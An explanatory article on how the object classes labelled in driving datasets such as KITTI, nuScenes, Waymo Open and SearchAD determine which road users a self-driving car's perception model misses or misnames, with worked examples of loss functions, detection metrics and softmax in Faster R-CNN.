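# How Training Data Determines Which Road Users a Self-Driving Car Fails to Recognise

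## How a car's perception model learns from labelled images

A self-driving car's perception model is a neural network that takes in camera images and, on many vehicles, laser measurements, and returns a list of nearby objects with a position and category for each. To teach it to recognise cyclists, engineers collect a large number of street images, have people mark the cyclists in them, and adjust the network until its output matches the marks. What the car recognises therefore depends heavily on where and when engineers collect the images and which kinds of object they choose to have marked. They almost always include cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but often leave out wheelchair users, horse-drawn carriages, loose animals and fallen cargo, which a model may then overlook or misidentify.

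### From sensor to brake

Suppose a cyclist is riding forty metres ahead of the car, close to the kerb. The car's cameras record her as a patch of pixels, which show colour and texture but give only indirect evidence of distance. Its lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return, records her as a small cloud of 3D points. This cloud shows her distance and shape, but it contains fewer points the farther away she is.

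A detector turns these measurements into a list of objects. Each entry has a box (a rectangle in the image or a cuboid on the road), a class such as "cyclist", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a confidence threshold, and the software drops every entry whose confidence is below it. The classical design, called a closed-set detector, can only assign an object a class from a fixed list or treat it as background, in which case the object gets no entry.

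The detector processes each image separately, many times a second, so the software must then work out whether a cyclist in one image is the same cyclist as in the last. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, describes tracking as the step that gives each object a lasting identity. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's current position from its last known position and speed, then corrects that estimate with the new detection. Motion prediction uses the track to forecast the object's path over the next several seconds.

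Planning comes next, combining the forecasts with the map and the car's own position. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into three levels: a path to the destination, a choice of behaviour, and the exact motion. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a control layer then converts the planned trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car may brake slightly and give the cyclist half a metre more room.

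Her class label travels along this chain with the box. Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes data for training motion predictors. *Waymo Open Dataset*, a documentation page for py123d, software that converts such data, lists the road user types as vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and other. A predictor trained with these types can learn how each one tends to move. Pedestrians can step sideways, unlike cars, and cyclists may swerve round a pothole or filter between lanes of stationary traffic. If a vehicle has stood at the kerb throughout its track, the sensible forecast is that it will stay there, though a cautious planner still allows for an opening door. If a waiting cyclist is labelled "vehicle", her measurements don't change, but the predictor may now forecast that she will stay still, as it would for a parked car.

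If the perception model doesn't detect an object, the car's software doesn't track it or predict its movement. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that later modules then have nothing to act on and no sign that an object was missed. The car may still stop if another part of its software, such as a check on raw lidar returns, registers an obstacle.

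Some cars no longer use this chain. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced it with a single network that turns camera input into steering and pedal commands, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Engineers train such end-to-end systems largely to imitate human drivers, so the systems don't need a list of classes between perception and planning. They still depend on their training data. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic about the approach but concede that imitation falls short where examples are sparse or absent, and they describe a second stage of training on rare and simulated cases to compensate.

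Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data into explicit objects with semantic attributes. The network also produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. A vision-language model trained from Google's Gemini handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a separate layer checks the planned trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* infers from a 2024 Waymo research paper that each object now reaches the predictor as a learned vector. If that is right, the class label matters less than it did in older systems, because it is no longer the only description of the object that the predictor receives. Waymo still uses explicit objects in its fleet, which has driven some 200 million autonomous miles. In August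 2026, its head of onboard software argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that competitors' reliance on a single end-to-end system introduces risks.

### Training on boxes

In supervised training, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. To train a detector, engineers first decide which classes of object to label and write instructions for the annotators, who then draw a box around every object in those classes and name it. This takes a lot of work. One public Waymo dataset has 12.6 million 3D boxes for its lidar data, in only four classes. During training, the network receives an image and proposes boxes with a probability for each class. A formula called the loss function compares the proposals with the annotators' boxes and calculates a penalty. An algorithm then shifts the network's internal weights slightly in the direction that lowers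 the penalty. The cycle repeats over the whole collection, usually many times.

One part of the penalty measures how far a proposed box lies from the true one, and the other measures the error in the predicted class. The class penalty is often cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the labelled class. If the annotator's label is "cyclist" and the network gave "cyclist" a probability of 0.9, the class penalty is 0.11. If the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30, about twenty times as much.

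In training, the correct answer for any region where no annotator drew a box is "background", whatever the region contains and however close or important it is. The same formula applies. Suppose a sheep is standing in the lane, sheep are not on the class list, and the network gives that region a probability of 0.1 for background and spreads the other 0.9 over the listed classes. The penalty is again 2.30, the same as for giving a real cyclist a probability of 0.1. Detectors that follow this scheme differ in how they sample and weight background regions, but the correction always pushes the network towards answering "background". Ilyas and colleagues write that a detector explicitly learns not to detect object classes that carry no label.

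### Scoring a detector

Researchers test a detector by running it on annotated images that they held back from training and comparing its boxes with the annotators'. Two boxes usually count as a match if their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a set threshold. If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction is a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but a miss at 0.7. For 3D boxes, IoU is calculated from volumes instead of areas.

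Suppose an image has four annotated objects and the detector returns five boxes. Three of the boxes lie on annotated objects, with IoUs of 0.67, 0.82 and 0.91. The other two lie on nothing an annotator marked, and one annotated object gets no box. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, three of the five boxes are correct, so precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector found, which is three out of four, or 0.75. At a threshold of 0.75, the box with an IoU of 0.67 no longer counts as correct, and recall drops to 0.50.

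Average recall (AR) averages recall over several IoU thresholds, so it doesn't depend on a single one. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) proposed the range from 0.5 to 1, on the grounds that a box with less overlap is hard to classify and needs a large correction before it is useful. It also found that recall at 0.5 alone, the traditional measure, poorly predicted a full detector's performance. The widely used COCO benchmark, a collection of everyday photographs, uses ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the example, the box with an IoU of 0.67 passes four of them, the one with 0.82 passes seven, the one with 0.91 passes nine, and the missed object passes none. That makes 20 passes out of a possible 40, so the AR is 0.50.

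Average recall (AR) is usually reported with a cap on the number of boxes per image, because a detector that may return more boxes will tend to find more objects. *Visual Semantic Information Pursuit* (2019) describes the COCO convention, which uses caps of 1, 10 and 100. A related figure, average precision (AP), summarises how precision changes as the confidence threshold falls and recall rises.

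Real results are often worse than those in the example. Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector only on ordinary street classes and tested it on RoadObstacle, a set of obstacles outside those classes. Any box on an obstacle counted as a detection, whatever class the detector gave it. The detector found 142 obstacles, missed 415 and drew 144 false boxes, for a recall of 25 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent.

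All these figures depend on which classes the annotators labelled in the test images. If they did not label sheep, a detector can miss every sheep without lowering its recall, but correctly drawing a box around one lowers its precision.

### What "unlike the training data" means

A model's inputs are *in distribution* when they resemble its training data and *out of distribution* (OOD) when they do not. In driving, OOD often refers more narrowly to objects outside the class list; *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the example of a dead animal on the road. The broader meaning has two parts, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines using probabilities, where X stands for the inputs, in this case images, and Y for their labels.

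- Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while the labels stay as they were. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) offers the case of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian.
- Semantic shift is a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, and it brings a change in P(X) with it, because a new kind of object also means new pixels. Taken literally this would include a city with twice as many cyclists. In detection the term normally means that a class has turned up which is not on the list.

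*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changes in conditions, such as lighting, as independent of the appearance of unfamiliar objects, so one image can differ from the training images in both ways. For example, a car diverted through an unfamiliar tunnel by a bridge closure may encounter strange light and strange objects together.

Automotive engineers call a rare and difficult situation a *corner case*, and they have mostly defined the term by listing examples. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists reflect what people find difficult and ignore what is in the training data. They note that one earlier catalogue counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sold self-driving systems that worked only in traffic jams. They instead define a new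 image *x* with label *y* as a corner case if P(*x*, *y*), estimated from the whole training set, is close to zero. The case is semantic if the label and the patch of image that shows the object both have a probability near zero while the image as a whole looks ordinary. It is covariate if the image as a whole has a probability near zero but the label does not.

An object or scene is therefore a corner case only relative to a training set, and it stops being one when the set includes enough examples of it. The definition's weak point is the phrase "close to zero", because nobody can directly measure the probability of a street image. Schmidt and colleagues estimate it from the internal features of a trained network, so two networks can give different estimates for the same image. Four difficult cases show how widely the definitions apply.

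A pedestrian in fog is the easiest case. Pedestrians are one of the labelled classes and fog changes the whole image, so the shift is covariate if the training images were clear. The size of the shift depends on how dense the fog is. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog of three densities to German city scenes and measured how well a statistical test could tell the foggy images from clear ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The test scored 68 for the lightest fog and 98.5 for the densest. The lightest fog also had little effect on the accuracy of one segmentation network, which labels every pixel, but that accuracy (mean IoU) fell from 75.8% in the lightest fog to 68.5% in the densest.

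A horse-drawn carriage in an otherwise ordinary street is a semantic shift if the training images contain no carriages. The definition requires both the label and the patch of pixels to have zero probability in the training data. If the cars that gathered the images passed carriages every day and the annotators left them unboxed, the label has zero probability but the pixels do not, so the carriage doesn't meet the definition.

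Neither formula covers a cyclist carrying a ladder. The label is common because the rider belongs to a listed class, and the image is common because the street looks normal. Only the patch showing the rider and ladder is unusual. Schmidt and colleagues intend semantic cases to include unknown variants of known categories, but their formula requires a rare label, and "cyclist" is not one. The practical answer is to treat the rider as a listed object with an unfamiliar look and the ladder as an unlisted object. The annotation instructions then need to specify whether the box should enclose the ladder, since this affects the planner's estimate of the cyclist's width.

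A car on a trailer is a familiar object in an unusual position. Schmidt and colleagues say that such objects act like unknown objects if the model relies on location, and are not corner cases if it does not. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the definition of a corner case depend on the model, when it was supposed to depend only on the data. The label "car" is also correct, yet this car will never brake or change lane by itself, so a forecast that treats it as an independent vehicle rests on a false assumption.

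### Absent or unlabelled

An object can be missing from a model's training in two ways. It may not appear in any training image, or it may appear, perhaps thousands of times, without any annotator having drawn a box round it. In both cases the model has no labelled examples of the class. But when the object appears unlabelled, training also corrects the model towards classifying it as background, which doesn't happen when the object is absent.

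Several papers deal with this difference. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) separates "known unknown" classes, which are in the training data as background, from "unknown unknown" classes, which appear only when the model is in use. The method in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) assumes that unknown objects are already in the training images, among the regions that count as background. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) treats a box as evidence that an object is there, but doesn't treat the lack of a box as evidence that there is no object.

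Annotators can also leave objects of listed classes unlabelled. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) notes that they may box only a few of the people in a crowd. Ordinary training then treats the rest as background. These omissions are noise for a pedestrian class with a great many boxed examples, but an unlisted class has no boxed examples to counteract being treated as background.

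A dataset's class list is usually public, but the full contents of its images are not catalogued anywhere, so it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether an unlabelled object appears in the images as background or is missing from them. Whether an object counts as background also depends on which labels a model uses. Waymo has labelled the pixels in 100,000 of its camera images with 28 categories, one of them ground animals, while the boxes in the same dataset cover only vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A dog in one of those images is a labelled object for a network trained on the pixel categories, but background for a network trained on the boxes.

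## What driving datasets label and what they leave out

Researchers train and compare detectors on a small number of public driving datasets. Each contains recordings from particular streets, the boxes or pixel labels that annotators added, and usually a benchmark, which is a fixed test with a public ranking. The builders of a dataset choose which classes to label when they write the annotation instructions, and then choose which classes the benchmark will score. Companies train their vehicles largely on private recordings and seldom publish the class lists, so the public datasets are only a partial guide to what a car on the road has been trained to recognise.

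### Seven class lists

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes KITTI as the first large driving dataset to combine several sensors with 3D boxes. Cityscapes has pixel labels rather than boxes, and BDD100K consists of dashcam video. The robotaxi company nuTonomy, later called Motional, recorded nuScenes using two small electric cars. SODA10M and ONCE come from China and consist mostly of unlabelled images, which researchers use to study learning without annotations.

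| Dataset | Year | Places | Images | Classes annotated | Classes scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2012 | Karlsruhe | 14,999 | 8 | 3: car, pedestrian, cyclist |
| Cityscapes | 2016 | 50 cities, mostly German | about 25,000 | 30, including road and sky | 19 |
| BDD100K | 2018 | United States, mainly New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| nuScenes | 2019 | Boston and Singapore | 1.4 million | 23 | 10 |
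| Waymo Open | 2019 | San Francisco, Mountain View, Phoenix | about 1 million | 4: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign | 3, without signs |
| SODA10M | 2021 | 32 Chinese cities | 10 million, plus 20,000 labelled | 6 | 6 |
| ONCE | 2021 | several Chinese cities | 7 million, a small part labelled | 5 | 3: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist |

The table gives the main object detection task for each dataset, except for Cityscapes, where it gives the pixel-labelling task. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) found no driving dataset with more than 23 detection classes. Datasets that label pixels had between 24 and 66 classes, partly because they also label surfaces such as road and vegetation.

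The number of images in a dataset has little to do with how many classes it labels. Waymo has about seventy times as many images as KITTI but half as many annotated classes. Local traffic has some influence on which classes are included. Of the seven datasets, only SODA10M includes the tricycle, a common delivery vehicle in Chinese cities. None has a class for horse-drawn carriages.

### How a category gets lost

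The simplest way for a dataset to leave out a road user is for nobody to annotate it. KITTI's eight classes are car, van, truck, tram, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist and "Misc", a class for leftovers such as trailers and Segways. Dogs have no class of their own. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched 11 existing datasets for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. In KITTI's training images they found 47 of the 90 and drew 9,840 boxes. Some of the boxes mark road signs or weather, and a few overlap with KITTI's own classes, but many mark objects that a detector trained on the original labels learns to treat as background.

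An object of a listed class can also have no box. Fong and colleagues report that the nuScenes team discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, because the object was probably hidden or far away. A camera may still record such an object clearly. At a distance, a small object is more likely than a lorry to fall between the laser beams, so the rule probably removes more boxes from the classes of small objects.

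A dataset can also merge a category into a broader one. Waymo's annotators give the label "vehicle" to everything they recognise as one, including hatchbacks, buses and fire engines. A model trained on these boxes still learns to find fire engines, so merging does much less harm than leaving them unboxed. But the model can't learn from these labels to tell a fire engine from a delivery van, and anyone who wants that distinction has to label the images again.

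Cityscapes uses the label "dynamic" for things that may be gone an hour later. The examples in its definition include movable bins, bags, prams, wheelchairs and animals. Benchmark scoring excludes all of them. The label groups bags with dogs, which a sensible driver would treat differently, because it serves only to keep these pixels out of the other classes.

In other cases annotators do label a category, and the benchmark then drops it. The nuScenes annotators distinguish adults, children, construction workers and police officers, all of whom the detection benchmark scores as "pedestrian". It also merges two kinds of bus. It removes nine classes altogether:

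- animals
- pushchairs
- wheelchairs
- people on scooters and similar devices
- ambulances
- police cars
- debris
- objects that people push or pull, such as shopping trolleys
- bicycle racks

Researchers usually train detectors on only the ten classes that count towards the benchmark score. The boxes around wheelchairs and animals then go unused, and the detector is trained to treat those regions as background. Detecting a wheelchair user also earns no credit in the benchmark, and labelling one as a pedestrian counts as a false positive.

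KITTI scores only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but its scoring is more lenient with a few of the other labelled classes. A detector loses no points for reporting a van as a car or a sitting person as a pedestrian, but it does lose points for reporting a "Misc" object as one of the scored classes.

### Why the lists stay short

The most obvious reason is the time labelling takes. Embacher and colleagues report that their annotators averaged more than a minute per image, which comes to more than 7,000 hours for 423,798 images. A longer class list also requires longer instructions and more decisions about borderline objects, and those decisions need checking. Fong and colleagues report that even 23 classes took several rounds of checking by the annotation company, Scale AI. The nuScenes team then reviewed the class and size of every tracked object and the position of every box, and found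 several missing annotations when they watched the scenes as video.

Automatic labelling is cheaper, but it can split one kind of object into several classes. Embacher and colleagues point to OpenAD, a dataset whose 206 classes came from an automatic process. Its preview release has separate classes called "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone".

Datasets also leave out some classes because they have too few examples of them. KITTI's benchmark includes only the classes with enough labelled objects for a meaningful evaluation, and Cityscapes excluded its rarest classes for similar reasons. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, an article from the data-software company Voxel51, Mostipak counted 493,322 boxes for cars in the part of nuScenes with public labels, compared with 1,072 for pushchairs and 49 for ambulances.

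The count of 49 boxes overstates how many different ambulances nuScenes contains, because its annotators labelled two moments per second. An ambulance that stays in view for ten seconds accounts for 20 boxes, so three ambulances could account for all 49. Once the builders divide these boxes between training and testing, a detector's score for ambulances might depend on a single vehicle. Leaving the class out of the ranking is therefore statistically reasonable, but it becomes a safety problem when developers treat the scored classes as a complete list of what a car needs to recognise.

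Researchers also want to compare new results with old ones, which favours the classes that earlier benchmarks used. Fong and colleagues, two of whom helped create nuScenes, argue that the dataset influenced many later ones and set standards that researchers still use. Class lists carry over most clearly within the nuScenes family. The same 23 classes reappear in Panoptic nuScenes, which labels individual lidar points and adds seven classes for surroundings such as vegetation, and in nuImages, a separate collection of 93,000 labelled images. Similarly, ONCE's annotators distinguish cars, buses and lorries, but its benchmark merges them into "vehicle", as Waymo does.

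The nuImages team tried to correct the imbalance by choosing about three-quarters of the images from those on which a detector was uncertain, with particular attention to bad weather, darkness and rare classes. Fong and colleagues give the bicycle as an example of a rare class. If even bicycles count as rare, this kind of selection is unlikely to yield many images of horses.

### SearchAD's manual search

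SearchAD, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, is the most thorough attempt so far to find which rare objects the public datasets already contain. Some earlier collections of unusual road scenes, such as *CODA*, contain only scenes their builders selected in advance. That makes rare objects look more common than they are and leaves out any that the selection method missed. For SearchAD, Embacher and colleagues had people inspect every image in the collection.

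The researchers used nine of the datasets in full. To avoid near-duplicate images, they used only the front and rear cameras from nuScenes and only the left camera from KITTI. An annotation company spent eight months labelling the images. Its annotators had to draw a box around every object on the list that they could recognise, provided it was less than 90% hidden. Each image was then reviewed at least twice, and the researchers checked a random tenth of each batch against a required accuracy of 98%.

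The list of 90 classes covers things that are rare in driving images, even if they are common elsewhere, such as pets. The selection criteria were effect on driving, danger if overlooked, and relevance to regulations on vulnerable road users. The list includes eight kinds of live animal, eleven things that people ride or sit in, such as wheelchairs and pushchairs, and seven kinds of trailer, including horse-drawn carriages. Another 23 classes are road signs, road markings, animal statues and scene conditions such as fog or an open car door.

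The instructions settle many borderline cases. A wheelchair's box includes the person in it, and an empty wheelchair still counts. A rollator (a wheeled walking frame) is a separate class. A dog on a poster doesn't count as a dog, but a lifelike dummy does. Animals outside the eight kinds go into a catch-all class, which is not among the 90.

| Source dataset | SearchAD classes found | SearchAD boxes | Images | Its own classes |
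|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapillary Traffic Sign | 90 | 128,167 | 105,830 | 313, all signs |
| Mapillary Vistas | 86 | 35,093 | 25,000 | 66 |
| BDD100K | 80 | 83,102 | 100,000 | 12 |
| WildDash2 | 80 | 5,032 | 5,068 | 26 |
| EuroCity Persons | 76 | 33,081 | 47,335 | 8 |
| Cityscapes | 75 | 31,037 | 24,998 | 30 |
| ACDC | 60 | 7,471 | 8,012 | 19 |
| nuScenes | 56 | 166,152 | 80,314 | 32 |
| IDD Segmentation | 52 | 12,192 | 10,003 | 30 |
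| KITTI | 47 | 9,840 | 14,999 | 8 |
| Lost and Found | 18 | 2,098 | 2,239 | 42 |

These figures come from Embacher and colleagues. Some of their class counts are higher than those in the earlier table because they include surfaces such as road and sky. The image counts total 423,798, but the 513,265 boxes come only from the 344,966 training and validation images. Embacher and colleagues keep the labels for the other 78,832 images private to use as a test. The *SearchAD* abstract on the website of CVPR, the conference that published the work, gives lower figures of 64 classes and more than 386,000 boxes, which probably describe an earlier version.

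A dataset's original purpose doesn't reliably indicate what its images contain. Mapillary's annotators labelled only traffic signs, yet its images are the only ones with all 90 of SearchAD's rare classes. BDD100K has 80 of them and nuScenes only 56, even though nuScenes has the longer class list and twice as many SearchAD boxes. Many of the nuScenes boxes probably mark traffic cones, which nuScenes' own annotators had already labelled. Mostipak puts the number of traffic cones in SearchAD at roughly 125,000, about a quarter of its boxes.

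Thirty of SearchAD's 90 classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the training and validation images, or less than one image in 1,300. Some appear in fewer than 50. Mostipak counted 32 boxes for firefighters, 14 for donkeys and 6 for medical personnel. The donkeys are in nine images, about one in every 38,000. Embacher and colleagues' own results are consistent with such low counts, since they imply that only one validation image contains firefighters. According to their comparison, SearchAD's classes are often about ten times rarer than those in CODA, which are about ten times rarer than the common classes in BDD100K.

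The smallest counts are less certain than they look, because even an accuracy of 98%, which is good for a large labelling project, allows for some missed objects. Two more images with donkeys would raise the donkey total by more than a fifth. Many of the objects are also tiny. In the category that includes balls, rollators and shopping trolleys, the median box covers less area than a square of 28 by 28 pixels. Rare classes can also depend heavily on one source. For example, 76% of the training images that show caravans come from the Mapillary sign dataset.

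SearchAD largely settles whether a rare object is missing from the images in these 11 datasets or present but unlabelled. Most of its 90 classes appear in most of the larger datasets, but in very small numbers. No search of this kind covers Waymo Open, SODA10M or ONCE.

### Deriving the list from traffic law

SearchAD still chose its 90 classes by judgement. Mori and colleagues object that datasets have come to define what a perception system must recognise, although their builders never derived the classes from what a driver must do. They propose a more systematic method based on the law. If the law requires a driver to behave differently towards two objects, the car must be able to tell them apart.

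They demonstrate the method on the German road traffic regulations. For each rule, they list the objects it mentions and what it requires of the driver. For instance, the rule on pedestrian crossings requires a car to let pedestrians cross, so the software has to recognise both pedestrians and crossings. They then put objects with identical requirements in the same category.

The categories then form a tree. In a simplified example, a driver doesn't have to do anything about a leaf on the road, so the leaf's set of requirements is empty and it goes at the root. The set for a wild animal is {avoid a collision}, and the set for a pedestrian is {avoid a collision, give way at a crossing}. The pedestrian category goes below the animal category because its set contains the animal's requirement and one more. If a new category could go in several places, the choice depends on the penalties for breaking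 the rules.

The law doesn't rank collisions in enough detail, so Mori and colleagues add safety categories. They separate vulnerable road users from people inside vehicles, and obstacles that could injure someone from those that would only damage the car. They also give separate categories to road users and obstacles that may move erratically, such as children and animals. They then divide these categories further by familiar names, because a tree and a wall may have the same legal status but look very different to a camera.

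The law alone accounts for 39 categories, about half of which are places and other things a car can't collide with. Six more came from safety considerations. Another 55 everyday names came from the regulations and 25 from existing datasets, most of them for static objects. The paper's discussion section instead lists 49 legal and safety categories and 100 everyday ones, without explaining the difference. On either count, the list is several times longer than any detection benchmark's, but it still leaves out the individual types of traffic sign.

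The most useful additions to the common lists are the broad obstacle categories. A fallen mattress and a lost exhaust pipe don't each need a class if the detector can label both "obstacle" and judge whether hitting them could hurt someone. A loose cow belongs with the obstacles that may move suddenly. Mori and colleagues note that a legal category applies to any object the car meets, including those that other researchers call out-of-distribution and don't divide further.

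The method also gives reasons to keep distinctions that benchmarks discard. German drivers must take special care around children, older people and people who need help, and must clear the way for an emergency vehicle with its blue lights and siren on. A list that follows these rules would separate children from adults and ambulances from vans. The nuScenes annotators already do both, so following the rules there would mostly mean restoring labels that the benchmark merges or drops. Waymo's boxes would need new labels. It is unclear whether people who need help could be identified from camera images.

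Mori and colleagues also question the standard benchmark practice of scoring every confusion between two classes as equally bad. Confusing a tree with a pole may not matter, but confusing a person with a pole could be fatal. The direction of the error matters too, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. The researchers looked for cases in which a car could safely fall back on a more general category when its classification was uncertain, and found only two in the whole tree of legal categories. Most other confusions between legal categories would lead the car to break a rule.

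There are good reasons to be cautious about the proposal. The authors applied it to one country's law, and they acknowledge that another country's might produce a different tree. They estimated the danger of each obstacle from its size and rigidity, without accident data. They also left out anything that changes over time, such as whether a traffic light is red or a siren is on, although the duty to make way for an ambulance depends on its siren. They didn't train a detector on the new categories, so nobody knows how well one would learn a class as varied as "obstacle that could injure someone". A detector would also have few pictures of firefighters to learn from, even if the law gives a reason to recognise them. By Mostipak's count, the annotators found only 32 in almost 345,000 images.

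## Why an object outside the class list is missed or misnamed

A closed-set detector can make two errors with an object that isn't on its class list. It may draw a box around the object and give it a listed name, such as "car" for a horse-drawn carriage, or it may treat the object as background and draw no box. Both errors arise when the network turns its scores for an image region into probabilities, and changing the training data can turn one error into the other.

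### Forced choice

For each region it examines, the network computes a raw score for every class. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the training examples of that class. Scores can be any number, positive or negative, so many classifiers convert them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ₖ is the score for class *k*, and the sum runs over all the classes. The probabilities always add up to 1.

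Suppose a network with only three classes and no background class is given a picture of a carriage. It gives scores of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist. Softmax converts each score to a probability by dividing its exponential by the sum of all three exponentials. For car, this is 54.6 divided by 59.0, or 0.93. The carriage belongs to none of the three classes, but softmax still divides all the probability among them. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult give this forced choice as the reason networks confidently assign familiar names to images that mean nothing to people.

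An unfamiliar object often gets a higher probability for one class than for the others, so a confidence threshold may not remove it. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 7 from each score in the example gives −3, −6 and −6.5, and the probability of "car" is still 0.93. A region that resembles nothing on the list can therefore get the same confidence as one that strongly resembles a car, if its "car" score exceeds its other scores by the same amount.

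*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* describes an early remedy by Matan and colleagues, who added a constant to the bottom of the fraction to represent "none of the above". With a constant of exp(2), or about 7.4, the probability of "car" is 0.82 for the original scores and less than 0.01 for the lowered scores.

### Background as a class

Many detectors replace that constant with a background class, whose score the network computes separately for each region. One is Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design that researchers still use for comparison. If the background score for the carriage is 2 and the other scores are unchanged, the probabilities are 0.82 for car, 0.11 for background, 0.04 for pedestrian and 0.02 for cyclist. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a car.

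If the background score is 5 instead, the probability of "car" falls to 0.26 and that of background rises to 0.72. The detector then draws no box, although the carriage looks as much like a car as before. It stops drawing the box when the background score passes about 3.9, where the probability of "car" is 0.5.

In this example the threshold removes the box; the high background probability alone would not. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that Faster R-CNN normally ignores the background probability when it selects its final boxes. With a threshold of 0.2, it would still report a car at a confidence of 0.26. Wu and colleagues instead discard any region where background has the highest probability. This rule could also discard objects on the class list. According to Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The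 Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, background can get a higher probability than the correct class even for these objects.

The background score depends on the training data. Suppose the carriage appears unboxed in a training image and the network gives background a probability of 0.11. As with the unboxed sheep, training treats "background" as the correct answer. The correction to each score is proportional to the gap between the network's probability and the correct one, so it raises the background score in proportion to 0.89 (1 − 0.11) and lowers the car score in proportion to 0.82. The unlabelled carriage has become a negative example, something the detector should not report. Because the network uses the same weights for every region, the correction also affects other objects that look like the carriage.

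Wu and colleagues estimated how common unlisted objects are by running a separate, pre-trained model on 10,000 test images from BDD100K, the American dashcam dataset. The model detected at least one unlisted object in 1,652 images, or about one in six. Unlisted objects probably appear at a similar rate in the training images.

Labelled cars have the opposite effect, because each one teaches the network to associate wheels, windows and painted bodywork with "car", and a carriage may have all three. The public part of nuScenes has almost half a million car boxes, so a handful of unlabelled carriages would do little to offset them. A rare object that resembles a listed class is therefore more likely to be misnamed, while one that often appears without a label, or looks like roadside scenery, is more likely to be missed. These are only tendencies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based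 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an ordinary traffic cone that a detector mistakes for a pedestrian, although cones are common in the background of its training data.

An unlabelled object also has to be among the regions the detector trains on before it can serve as a negative example. Bunel, Guériau and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception*, describe how the first stage of Faster R-CNN picks 256 candidate boxes at random from each image, half of them negative examples. Suppose an image has 20,000 candidate boxes, of which 50 lie on the carriage. The 128 negatives will include at least one of those 50 in only about a quarter of the passes through the image. The other negatives mostly show road, sky and buildings. The second stage trains on regions proposed by the first, so if the first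 stage proposes the carriage, it has a much better chance of serving as a negative example in the second.

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* tested how far such training carries over to objects that never appeared in it. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The network gave most of them a high probability of being some digit. The researchers then trained another network with Latin letters as a background class. This network treated most of the Devanagari characters as background, but it still gave many of them a high probability of being a digit.

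A street detector probably has a harder task, because a carriage resembles road and sky less than one script resembles another. The paper also points out that a background class forces the network to group everything unlisted together in its internal features, even objects that differ greatly from each other or closely resemble a listed class.

### Where a two-stage detector loses an object

Faster R-CNN processes an image in two main stages, then filters the results. A carriage can drop out at several points along the way.

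The first stage, the region proposal network, places candidate boxes of several sizes across the image and gives each an "objectness" score, which estimates whether it contains an object. In training, a candidate counts as positive if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7. According to Bunel and colleagues, all other candidates count as negative, including those that fit an unlabelled carriage perfectly. They conclude that the network becomes too specialised in the listed classes and may fail to propose anything else.

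Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) rely more heavily on the proposal stage in *Towards Open World Object Detection*. This stage's output has no class names, so they treat high-scoring proposals that match no annotation as probable unlisted objects. The disagreement is partly one of degree, because a network trained only on listed objects can still respond to features that other objects share. Wu and colleagues write that the network's scores depend mostly on simple visual features, and a carriage has edges and a clear outline, as a van does.

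The first stage then ranks the candidates by score, removes those that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one, and keeps the best (1,000 in Bunel and colleagues' account). Because selection depends on rank, a carriage with quite a low score may be kept on an empty road but dropped on a crowded street, where each car and pedestrian can produce many high-scoring candidates.

The second stage classifies each proposal and adjusts the position and size of its box. If it assigns most of the probability to background, the carriage is likely to be missed, and if it assigns most to "car", the carriage is detected but mislabelled.

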